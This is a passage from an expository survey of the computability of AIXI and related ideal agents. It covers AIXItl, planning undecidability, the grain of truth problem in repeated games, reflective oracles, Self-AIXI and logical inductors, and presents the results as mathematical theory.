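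The proof also limits how close a computable policy can come to the best available value. In μ, π eventually falls short of that value by about w, which is at least about 2^(−n) if π has a program of n bits. A computable policy that always comes within 2^(−1000) of the best value must therefore have a program of roughly 1,000 bits or more, apart from a constant. This resembles Legg's result that only a complex predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. Because AIXI is uncomputable, its list of possible environments does not include AIXI itself, which causes problems when the environment contains other agents like it.

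For some universal machines, even a rough approximation to AIXI would solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter built such a machine by giving extra weight to one particular environment. In this environment, once the observations have spelled out a number n in a simple code, the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. After the second, the environment runs the nth program and sends no further percept until that program halts, then gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI should take the second action exactly when the nth program halts. With Leike and Hutter's weights, the values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so the choices of any policy that always comes within 1/9 of the best value correctly determine whether each program halts.

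### Two sources of extra difficulty

An uncomputable agent may still be limit-computable, which means that a program can output a sequence of actions that eventually settles on the agent's action. The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on AIXI's place in the arithmetical hierarchy. A policy is "near-optimal" if its value after every history is within some fixed ε of the best possible. The two value formulas differ in how they treat environments that stop responding.

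| Value formula | Time | Optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Iterative | infinite, discounted | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Recursive | finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Recursive | infinite, discounted | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

Policies at Δ₂ are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the policy. At Δ₃, the program needs an oracle for the halting problem to do this, and at Δ₄ it needs a stronger oracle. For some universal machines, both entries in the second row are above Δ₂, because the policy would answer every Π₂ question, such as whether a given program halts on every input. For the other Δ₃ entries, the paper's lower bounds for AIXI show only that the policy can be as hard as the halting problem, which leaves open whether it is limit-computable.

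Ties between actions explain the difference between the last two columns. In the example with two buttons, an agent with three steps to live expects exactly 1.5 whichever button it presses first. A program that approximates the two values may find 1.498 for left and 1.499 for right, then 1.4997 for left and 1.4995 for right, and never settle on a button. To settle, it needs a fixed rule, such as "press left unless right is strictly better". Applying this rule requires knowing whether the two values are exactly equal, which can be one level harder than approximating them.

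A near-optimal agent can ignore small differences between the estimated values of actions. The program keeps its current choice until another action appears better by more than a set margin. Since the estimates converge, they eventually move too little to cause another change, and the final choice is close to the best. If the margin halves with each step, the agent's losses over its whole future stay below any chosen ε. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards 0 at any computable rate as the agent gets older, so the agent loses very little by giving up exact optimality.

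The iterative formula creates the other difficulty. Hutter had defined infinite-horizon AIXI by taking the total reward up to step m, averaging it over all histories of that length, and letting m grow:

V = lim Σ (γ₁r₁ + … + γ_m r_m) · P(e₁…e_m)

P is the probability of the percepts if the agent follows the policy. If the environment stops responding at step 10, there is no history of length 11, and the rewards of the first ten steps disappear from the total. The formula counts only histories that never end. The recursive formula instead multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it:

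W = Σ γ_k · r_k · P(e₁…e_k)

This sum runs over all steps k and all histories of length k, so a reward counts even if nothing follows it.

Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment that has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The second gives a small reward ε, after which the world continues forever with rewards of 0. Let ε be 0.01 and the first discount be 1/2. The iterative formula values the first action at 0 and the second at 0.005, so the agent takes the second and loses 99% of the reward it could have had. The recursive formula values them at 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent takes the first. The two formulas agree in environments that never stop responding. The iterative formula came from search methods used in games, and its flaw appears only because AIXI's hypotheses include environments that stop responding.

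The recursive formula also makes the values easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so extending the sum by another step can only increase it, and a program can approximate it from below. To get the value after a given history, the program divides the sum by the probability of that history, and the quotients converge, as they do for Solomonoff's predictions. With the iterative formula, a longer horizon may add new rewards but may also delete the rewards of histories that have ended. The program would have to determine which environments continue for ever, which is also why the version of Solomonoff's prior restricted to infinite outputs is not limit-computable. With the recursive formula and a small tolerance, AIXI is limit-computable even over an infinite future.

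### What an ended history means

The recursive formula in effect treats an environment that stops responding as the agent's death. The agent keeps the rewards it has collected and receives 0 from then on. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the missing probability could instead represent the agent's ignorance of its future, since a hypothesis that stops giving predictions may just leave what comes next unspecified. They know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

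The second reading becomes a decision rule if the value of a policy is defined as its expected reward under the worst ordinary probability distribution that assigns the missing probability to possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, calculates this worst-case value. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, and the result equals the recursive value.

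Reading a gap in the agent's predictions as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices when the lowest possible reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops without giving a reward. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If stopping means death, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky one has a value of 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst the agent can expect from then on is a reward of 1 per step, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, above that of the safe one.

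Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous *utility function*, a rule that scores whole histories and can replace the sum of rewards. Under the Choquet version, if a program can approximate the scores from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative, because later rewards may lower the total. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the result doesn't improve on the limit-computability that Leike and Hutter had already proved, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify preparing for the worst.

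### Whether an ideal must be limit-computable

Leike and Hutter require agents, as well as predictors, to be limit-computable. They argue that a model that is not limit-computable would be "useless to guide practical research", because it has no *anytime algorithm*, a program whose guesses converge and can be read at any time.

Such a program comes with no bound on how long it takes to converge. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a short proof that often no program can compute such a bound. Suppose a second program could calculate, for each question, a time after which the guesses no longer change. Running the first program for that long would give the answer, so the answer would be computable. Finding just one moment for each question at which the current guess is right would also make the answer computable. The obstacle remains even if each guess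 changes at most once.

This applies to the version of AIXI whose tolerance shrinks to 0. By the argument with the environment μ, no computable policy can have a shortfall that shrinks to 0 after every possible history, so no program can calculate how long to wait for that agent's decisions. Sterkenburg's objection to approximating Solomonoff's prior, that one must at some point stop and commit to an answer, therefore also applies to AIXI, which has to act at every step. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter had already described the convergence for AIXI as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

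It is also doubtful that an ideal needs to be limit-computable to be useful. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a working agent modelled on AIXI, which learned to play a simplified Pac-Man from partial observations. The standard definition of AIXI for an infinite future was then the iterative one, whose near-optimal version is not limit-computable for some universal machines. The program planned only a few steps ahead, and near-optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime is limit-computable, so the example is open to objection. But the program also replaced the mixture over all environments with a much smaller, computable class, and what it could learn depended on this choice rather than on AIXI's place in the hierarchy. An ideal that serves only as an upper limit, as in *From AGI to ASI*, doesn't have to be approximable.

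Leike and Hutter's requirement that an agent be limit-computable was more successful as a test of definitions. It led them to replace a formula that made an agent choose a reward of ε over a reward of 1. That fault would have been worth correcting even if the new formula had been no easier to approximate.

### AIXItl, a computable substitute

A program can imitate AIXI if the designer limits the resources of the policies it has to compete with. Restricting the mixture to environments with short, fast programs while keeping the exhaustive planning gives a guarantee that Hutter found too weak. In chess, for example, the agent would be guaranteed only to play at least as well as a brute-force player that searches every continuation, and within a reasonable time such a player looks only a few moves ahead and plays very badly.

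In Hutter's design, AIXItl, candidate programs compete for control of each action. The designer sets a maximum program length l, a maximum proof length, and a maximum number of computation steps t that a program may use per action. Before each action, every candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it would earn if it stayed in control. To stop programs from winning with inflated estimates, AIXItl admits only those for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward under ξ, whatever the history.

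1. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every text up to the maximum proof length. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which one of these texts is a valid proof that the program never overestimates its reward.
2. At each step of its life, it runs all of these programs on the history. If a program takes longer than t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to 0.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

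No program can decide in general whether a given program ever overestimates its reward. The answer depends on that program's behaviour over infinitely many histories and on the uncomputable mixture ξ. The first stage instead checks whether a given text is a valid proof that the program never overestimates, which a program can decide. If the formal theory is sound, AIXItl never admits a program that overestimates, but it may reject some that do not. Hutter notes that the required statement about a good program may be true but unprovable in the chosen theory, or all its proofs may exceed the length limit.

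Useful candidates exist because a program can approximate AIXI's finite-lifetime value from below, up to a scaling factor that is the same for all candidates. The program can run this approximation for a fixed time and report the result. It is straightforward to prove that this estimate is never too high, and with more time it gets arbitrarily close to the true value. Wyeth and Hutter's result about approximation from below can help to prove that AIXItl converges to AIXI as its limits grow, provided the proof system is strong enough.

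Each action takes on the order of 2^l · t steps of computation. For programs of up to 100 bits, which is far too short for most purposes, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The search for proofs usually takes far more steps, on the order of L² · 2^L, where L is the maximum proof length in bits, because a proof about a program normally has to be much longer than the program. With L at 1,000, the search would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. AIXItl is computable, so undecidability does not rule it out, but the number of steps it needs makes it unusable.

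AIXItl's optimality theorem is also weaker than one might expect, because it compares programs' provable estimates of reward, not the rewards they earn. It guarantees that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any admissible program within the limits. A program that acts very well but cannot justify a high estimate loses to a mediocre one that can. Control may also pass from one program to another at any step, and a program may be bad at continuing a plan that a different one began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's position in the middle of a chess game.

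*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes AIXItl's fixed limits on program length and computation time. It describes environments in languages in which every program halts, such as typed lambda calculi, so the agent always computes its predictions in finite time. By a diagonal argument, no such language can express every program that always halts, so every agent of this kind leaves out some computable environments.

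### Planning when the environment is known

AIXI has to learn which environment it is in. Leike and Hutter show that if an agent already knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops responding, near-optimal planning with discounted rewards is computable. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the eighth step is worth at most 1/256, so an agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can search just eight steps ahead. Exactly optimal planning is only limit-computable, because actions can tie.

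Without discounting, planning can be undecidable even in a fully known world with finitely many states. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for agents that have only probabilistic information about the current state. In the simplest case, the agent observes nothing. For example, a robot without sensors might have to choose a list of commands in advance to reach its charger in a building whose plan it knows. It also knows the probability that each command will move it from one room to another. The problem is to decide whether any list brings it to the charger with a probability above 1/2. The probability is easy to calculate for any particular list, so a search through all lists will eventually find a successful one if it exists. If none exists, the search may never end, because there is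 no limit on how long a successful list might be.

The proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, machines with finitely many states that read a text and move between states at random. One can design the building so that the robot reaches the charger only if its list of commands spells out a complete run of a given program, from start to halt. The rooms serve to check the list. Finitely many rooms cannot store long stretches of the run, but random moves between them can detect mistakes with a useful probability. If the program halts, a list that repeats the correct run often enough almost certainly succeeds. If the program never halts, every list contains a mistake and almost certainly fails. Even a rough estimate of the best chance of success would therefore show whether the program halts.

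Madani, Hanks and Condon also proved that, with discounted rewards, it is undecidable whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's result. In a known world, a program can calculate the best discounted value to any chosen precision, which is enough to plan well. But if that value exactly equals the threshold, no finite precision will confirm that it isn't slightly higher.

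## Agents whose environment contains agents like themselves

AIXI learns to predict its environment if that environment is one of its hypotheses. Its hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and an environment that contains a second AIXI is not one of them. Suppose it were, and that the second AIXI breaks ties between actions by a fixed rule, so its actions are deterministic. A program could then find the second AIXI's next action by approximating the probability of each action from below until one exceeded 1/2. But Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute AIXI's actions. So when two AIXIs interact, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other, and their guarantees no longer apply.

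Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem by itself. One could let the hypotheses consult an oracle for the halting problem, but an agent that plans over all of them can't be computed even with that oracle, so again none of them can contain it.

### Two players who predict each other

Matching pennies is a standard game for studying this problem. Players A and B each put down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time, and each has the other's source code. A could run B's program to predict B's move and copy it, while B could run A's program and play the opposite. But when A runs B's program, that program runs A's, which runs B's again, and so on, so neither player ever moves.

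*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a better prediction method would not help. If both programs are deterministic, each plays either heads or tails. Suppose A plays heads. If B foresees this, B plays tails, and if A foresees that in turn, A plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that A plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. A halting oracle would not help either, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the opponent is now a program that uses the oracle.

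A single agent has the same difficulty predicting itself, because a program that could apply an exact prediction method to its own text could also do the opposite of what the method predicted.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. If B plays heads with probability q, A wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Unless q is 1/2, one of these is better and A should always choose it. B is in the same position, so the only stable outcome is for both to toss a fair coin. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A player now predicts well if they know the probabilities with which the opponent will act, even though they can't predict how the coin will land. The definition doesn't cover how players who don't initially know each other's strategies would reach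 an equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who each start with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies, update it after every round, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. They proved that if each prior gives a positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. They called this condition on the priors a *grain of truth*.

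The condition is hard to satisfy because the opponent's strategy is a best response to beliefs about the first player. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small class that Kalai and Lehrer found for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player always does better by defecting than by cooperating, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class defects for ever once either player has defected. The strategies differ only in the round in which they will defect if nobody has done so yet, and one of them never defects first. A player who believes that the opponent uses such a strategy only has to decide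 when to defect first. If the opponent will probably defect in round 10, for example, the best plan may be to defect in round 9. That plan is also in the class, as is every other best response, but the class contains only this one kind of strategy.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability. Starting with a smaller class and adding whatever is missing may never end, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Adding A's best response to B's hypotheses changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best response, which may now be missing from A's hypotheses. Adding it there changes A's best response, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point that already contains the agents that reason about it.

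### Two impossibility results

By Putnam's diagonal argument, every rule for predicting an opponent's moves fails against some opponent, so players have to restrict their hypotheses to some class. Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that many natural classes cannot work.

Nachbar asked whether players could restrict their hypotheses without assuming in advance that they are close to an equilibrium. To avoid that assumption, the class of strategies should be *neutral*. Among other things, a neutral class does not depend on the payoffs and treats the players alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. For every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy might have made. The usual limits on complexity, such as a limit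 on how many past rounds a strategy can depend on, all give neutral classes.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1. Take any deterministic strategy s for A in a neutral class. The class for B contains a strategy that computes each move of s and plays the opposite. Against this opponent, s loses every round, although A could get 0 on average by tossing a coin. If A's beliefs allowed A to learn to predict this opponent, A would eventually foresee each loss, and s would not be a best response. So either A's best response lies outside the class, or the class contains an opponent that A cannot learn to predict.

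Randomising doesn't avoid the problem. A player should randomise only between moves that seem equally good, so if a randomising strategy is a best response, then so is every deterministic strategy that uses only moves the randomising strategy might make. By neutrality, the class contains one of these deterministic strategies, and the argument applies to it.

Suppose each player believes the other remembers only the last ten rounds. Each will try to work out the other's habits from the whole record of play, which requires remembering more than ten rounds. Both then use a strategy that the other had ruled out.

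Nachbar's theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however much the players care about the future. It also covers every two-player game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players are impatient enough. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised it further. Rational players can still predict each other, as they do in a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem shows that open-mindedness is not enough to explain their success, and that much of the coordination must take place before the first round.

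Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. They replaced the money in matching pennies with prizes. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A chooses heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and if A chooses tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player's tastes are private and set at random before the first round, and the value of each prize can be any real number in some range.

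B will randomise only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Let the coke be worth 1.10 to B and the chips 0.90, and let buying a cone cost B 2.00 and buying a shake 3.00. If B expects A to play heads with probability p, then heads is worth 0.90(1 − p) − 2.00p to B, and tails is worth 1.10p − 3.00(1 − p). These are equal only if p = 39/70. B bases the prediction on the history of play, and there are only countably many finite histories, so B can make only countably many different predictions. Since tastes are drawn at random, the probability that any of these predictions would make B exactly indifferent is zero. B therefore never randomises, and neither does A. In every round each player definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails, so they cannot both predict well, for the same reason that the two deterministic programs cannot.

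This version assumes the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, whatever their priors and whatever method they use to learn. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, some predicted probability differs substantially from the true one "a positive fraction of the time". An outside observer may not notice these prediction errors. In matching pennies, for example, if each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though the players never learn to predict the next round.

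### How a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for programs to reason about each other without contradiction. They consider programs that can toss coins and can consult an oracle about programs of the same kind, including those that consult the same oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a fraction p: is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p? If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, a *reflective oracle* must follow these rules:

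| Probability that M returns 1 | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| above p | always yes |
| below p | always no |
| exactly p | yes or no at random, with any fixed probability |

Each random answer is independent of the others, even if the question is the same.

The third rule defeats the diagonal argument. Let L be a program that uses the oracle to find whether it is more likely to return 1 or 0, then returns the less likely value. It obtains its own source code, queries the oracle on whether it returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so L returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

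1. If r is above 1/2, L returns 1 with a probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, so r is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If r is below 1/2, L returns 1 with a probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, so r is 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. If r is exactly 1/2, L returns 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

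The oracle must therefore toss a fair coin, and L's output is a fair coin toss too. Asking repeatedly doesn't help L. Suppose it asks the same question ten times and returns 0 only if all ten answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability r each time, L returns 0 with probability r¹⁰. The only consistent value of r makes r¹⁰ equal to 1/2, so r is about 0.933.

A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability that another program, or the program itself, will return 1. It queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range until the estimate is as precise as required. However, this method never determines whether the probability is exactly p.

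Some programs may never return anything. The oracle then answers as if the missing probability were divided between the outputs 0 and 1, and the definition allows any division. Asking the oracle whether M returns 1 therefore does not solve the halting problem, because the oracle may answer yes when M runs forever, having assigned the missing probability to 1.

However, no ordinary program can replace the oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to any precision, a second program could use it to calculate how the oracle would answer the question "does this program return 1 with a probability above 1/2?" about the second program itself, and then do the opposite. The second program tosses no coins and always halts, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

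### How agents use the oracle

An agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, needs to ask the oracle only one question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected values of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

The probability that E returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if action 1 is worth 0.8 and the other action is worth 0.6, E returns 1 with probability 0.6. The agent asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

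To produce its output, E simulates the environment once with each action and tosses a coin weighted by the difference between the results. The environment may contain other agents of the same kind, but each of them also asks one question and acts on the answer, so the simulation ends and the agents no longer simulate each other forever.

If two such agents play matching pennies, the oracle must answer both their questions with fair coin tosses. If it made A favour heads, B's best response would be tails, A's best response to that would also be tails, and some answer would break the rules. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in any game of this type, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows the rules for their questions. The randomness in the equilibrium comes from the oracle. The agents need no special treatment, since each is another program in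 the others' environment.

### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle's answers influence the probabilities that the questions are about, so it is not obvious that any oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once. The proof that one exists is a fixed-point argument. Any choice of answer probabilities for all the questions determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers would have been correct. A reflective oracle is a choice that gives correct answers about the behaviour it produces.

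For suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues derive such an oracle from John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium. They turn each question into a player who chooses yes or no. The payoff for yes is the probability that M returns 1, and the payoff for no is p. In an equilibrium, the player chooses yes when the probability is above p, chooses no when it is below, and may randomise when the two are equal. Further players provide independent copies of the answers for programs that consult the oracle more than once. For three questions about programs that consult the oracle at most twice, the construction requires 15 players. A more general fixed-point argument covers all questions together.

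That argument gives no method for finding the oracle. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Roughly, this is possible because a program can detect a wrong oracle in finite time. An oracle can be treated as an infinite table of answer probabilities. If the table sometimes answers no although M returns 1 with a probability above p, a program can discover this by running M with the table's answers until the probabilities of the runs that return 1 add up to more than p. It can detect a wrong yes in the same way. The program can therefore go through possible beginnings of the table, with each entry given to a few binary digits, and always keep the first one that it has not yet ruled out. Since a reflective oracle exists, some beginning of every length is never ruled out, and the program's choice eventually stops changing.

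Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. The definition does not fix how an oracle completes programs that never halt, and these completions can encode any information.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Fallenstein's agents know each other's programs. Wyeth and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem by using a reflective oracle for agents that have to learn. Their class consists of all strategies that a coin-tossing program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle, including every computable strategy.

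The class also contains a mixture that gives every member a positive weight. The class of ordinary computable strategies has no such mixture, because no program can list exactly the programs that always produce a next action. With the oracle, every program defines a strategy, because the oracle supplies an action wherever the program would run forever.

Finally, the class contains a best response to beliefs of this kind. A program can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action and to compare two actions. If their values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal, so ties cause no problem here, although they make exactly optimal AIXI harder to compute than near-optimal AIXI. With the right oracle, an exactly optimal version of AIXI that plans over this larger class is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures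 in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this is a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself.

By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players who know the rules of a repeated game and assign positive probability to their opponents' actual strategies eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. If they care little about the future, their play in matching pennies approaches fair coin tossing, although they are not designed to randomise.

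The main theorem of Wyeth and colleagues also covers players who do not know the game and may not even know that other players exist. A player who always takes the best action according to current beliefs may never learn enough, because exploring can seem too dangerous. These players therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which each player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game with any number of players. For any margin ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response to the others approaches 1 as the game goes on.

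Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class is not neutral: it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic member can follow. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and in the round matching its position, it makes a move that the randomising strategy would never make in that round.

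Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, whereas Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable games. Computable numbers are countable, so Foster and Young's random draw would almost never produce payoffs that the new theorem covers, but any payoff that somebody could write down or program is computable. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs, through the way it completes programs that never halt, until two actions have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young's players cannot do this for themselves.

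### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also apply this kind of learning to itself. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would receive if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. This replaces AIXI's exhaustive search through future plans. The design requires a class of strategies that includes the agent's own, which Catt and colleagues did not supply. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the class based on a reflective oracle meets this requirement. Self-AIXI can then hold consistent beliefs about its own strategy, because it predicts the probabilities of its actions and the oracle can randomise wherever an exact prediction would be contradictory.

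Consistent self-prediction does not guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for some universal machines, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own actions after that may never learn to play a best response to its own beliefs, even when its hypotheses include the truth. Intuitively, an agent that expects to waste an opportunity has no reason to create it, so it never finds out whether it would have used it well. The result refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic classes of hypotheses cause this failure. Agents that plan further ahead over time avoid the problem.

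Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct way to make AIXI part of the world it predicts, without any oracle. Their *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including its own actions. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this design fails. In one example, the environment returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as the next percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI also weights its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, and for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percept keeps dropping noticeably below 1.

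If the predictions are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in this environment and in every other deterministic one that keeps responding. Almost all of the missing probability is therefore the semimeasure's gap, the probability that the history stops, and very little goes to the wrong percept. On these sequences, joint AIXI would repeatedly predict that its world might be about to end. However, the proof needs an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI chooses its own. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI's own actions would ever cause the failure, and whether rescaling works in environments that involve chance.

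Meulemans and colleagues return to oracles. Their agents consider whole *universes*, programs that produce the agent's actions together with everything else. They introduce a second kind of oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about one mixture of all the universes that use it, and they compare it with a reflective oracle:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
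|---|---|---|
| Question | Does program M return 1 with a probability above p? | Does the mixture give the next bit a probability above p? |
| Programs that never halt | Oracle shares out the missing probability | Missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Same for all agents |
| Planning | Can be exact and over an infinite future | Approximate and a finite number of steps ahead |

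The second oracle is closer to Solomonoff's prior because arbitrary completions do not affect its predictions, but it requires the agents to share a prior as well as an oracle.

These agents need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. If two identical copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But an agent that models itself and its copy with one program may treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, which accounts for similarities between agents and has each agent respond well to its own beliefs. This guarantee is weaker in one respect, since an agent's beliefs about the results of actions it never takes may remain wrong.

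### The cost of sharing an oracle

All these results assume that the players use the same oracle, and the choice of oracle can determine how they act. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose a side of the road. In one equilibrium both keep left, in another both keep right, and in a third both choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If one driver uses an oracle that selects "left" and the other uses one that selects "right", they collide, even though each correctly follows their own oracle.

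The shared oracle therefore supplies the kind of coordination that, by Nachbar's theorem, must happen before the first round. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for players in general, and suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is also less troubling for an agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself and an environment without other oracle users. The guarantees still hold in that case, as long as the environment belongs to the agent's class. The theorem shows that a large class of agents can have accurate beliefs about one another, but not how independently designed agents would come to have them.

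There is also no known limit on how long the players take to get close to equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues give a bound on an agent's total prediction error, which is lower the more weight the agent's prior gives to the truth, as with Solomonoff's prior. But the bound does not limit when the errors occur, and the agent needs the oracle to make its predictions. A real machine could use only its current guesses about the oracle's answers, and the theorems do not cover a player who acts before those guesses have settled.

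## Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to what they cannot prove

The players in the last section could ask an oracle about each other's programs. An ordinary program has no oracle, yet it may need to estimate what another program will do before it can finish running that program or prove what it will do. Observing the world does not remove this uncertainty. Anyone can calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but someone who hasn't is still unsure.

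Standard probability theory does not describe such a person. It requires probabilities to be *coherent*, which means that logical truths have probability 1 and that, if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. A statement is therefore at least as probable as anything that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic imply the correct digit, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit too.

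### Coherent beliefs about arithmetic are uncomputable

No program can calculate coherent probabilities for all arithmetical sentences if the axioms of Peano arithmetic have probability 1. Suppose that a program could, to any precision. One could then go through all the sentences in order and build a list of accepted ones:

1. Let C be the statement that everything accepted so far is true. Its probability is above 0. (At the start the list is empty, and the probability is 1.)
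2. For the next sentence φ, the probabilities of "C and φ" and "C and not φ" add up to the probability of C, so at least one of them is above 0. Calculate both ever more precisely until one is certainly above 0.
3. Accept φ or "not φ" accordingly, and go on to the next sentence.

The list eventually contains every sentence or its negation. It never contradicts the axioms, because any C that contradicted them would have probability 0. The list is therefore a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

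No such extension exists. Let E be a program that obtains its own text and finds out whether the list contains "E returns 0". E returns 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. This calculation is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove what E returns. If the list contains "E returns 0", then E returns 1. Otherwise the list contains the negation of that sentence, and E returns 0. In both cases, the axioms refute a sentence on the list.

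A program can still produce a series of estimates that *approach* coherent probabilities, as Abram Demski showed in 2012. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues wanted an ideal reasoner to approach certainty in a general statement as it sees more of its instances, if all of them are true. But Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate coherent probabilities that meet this requirement.

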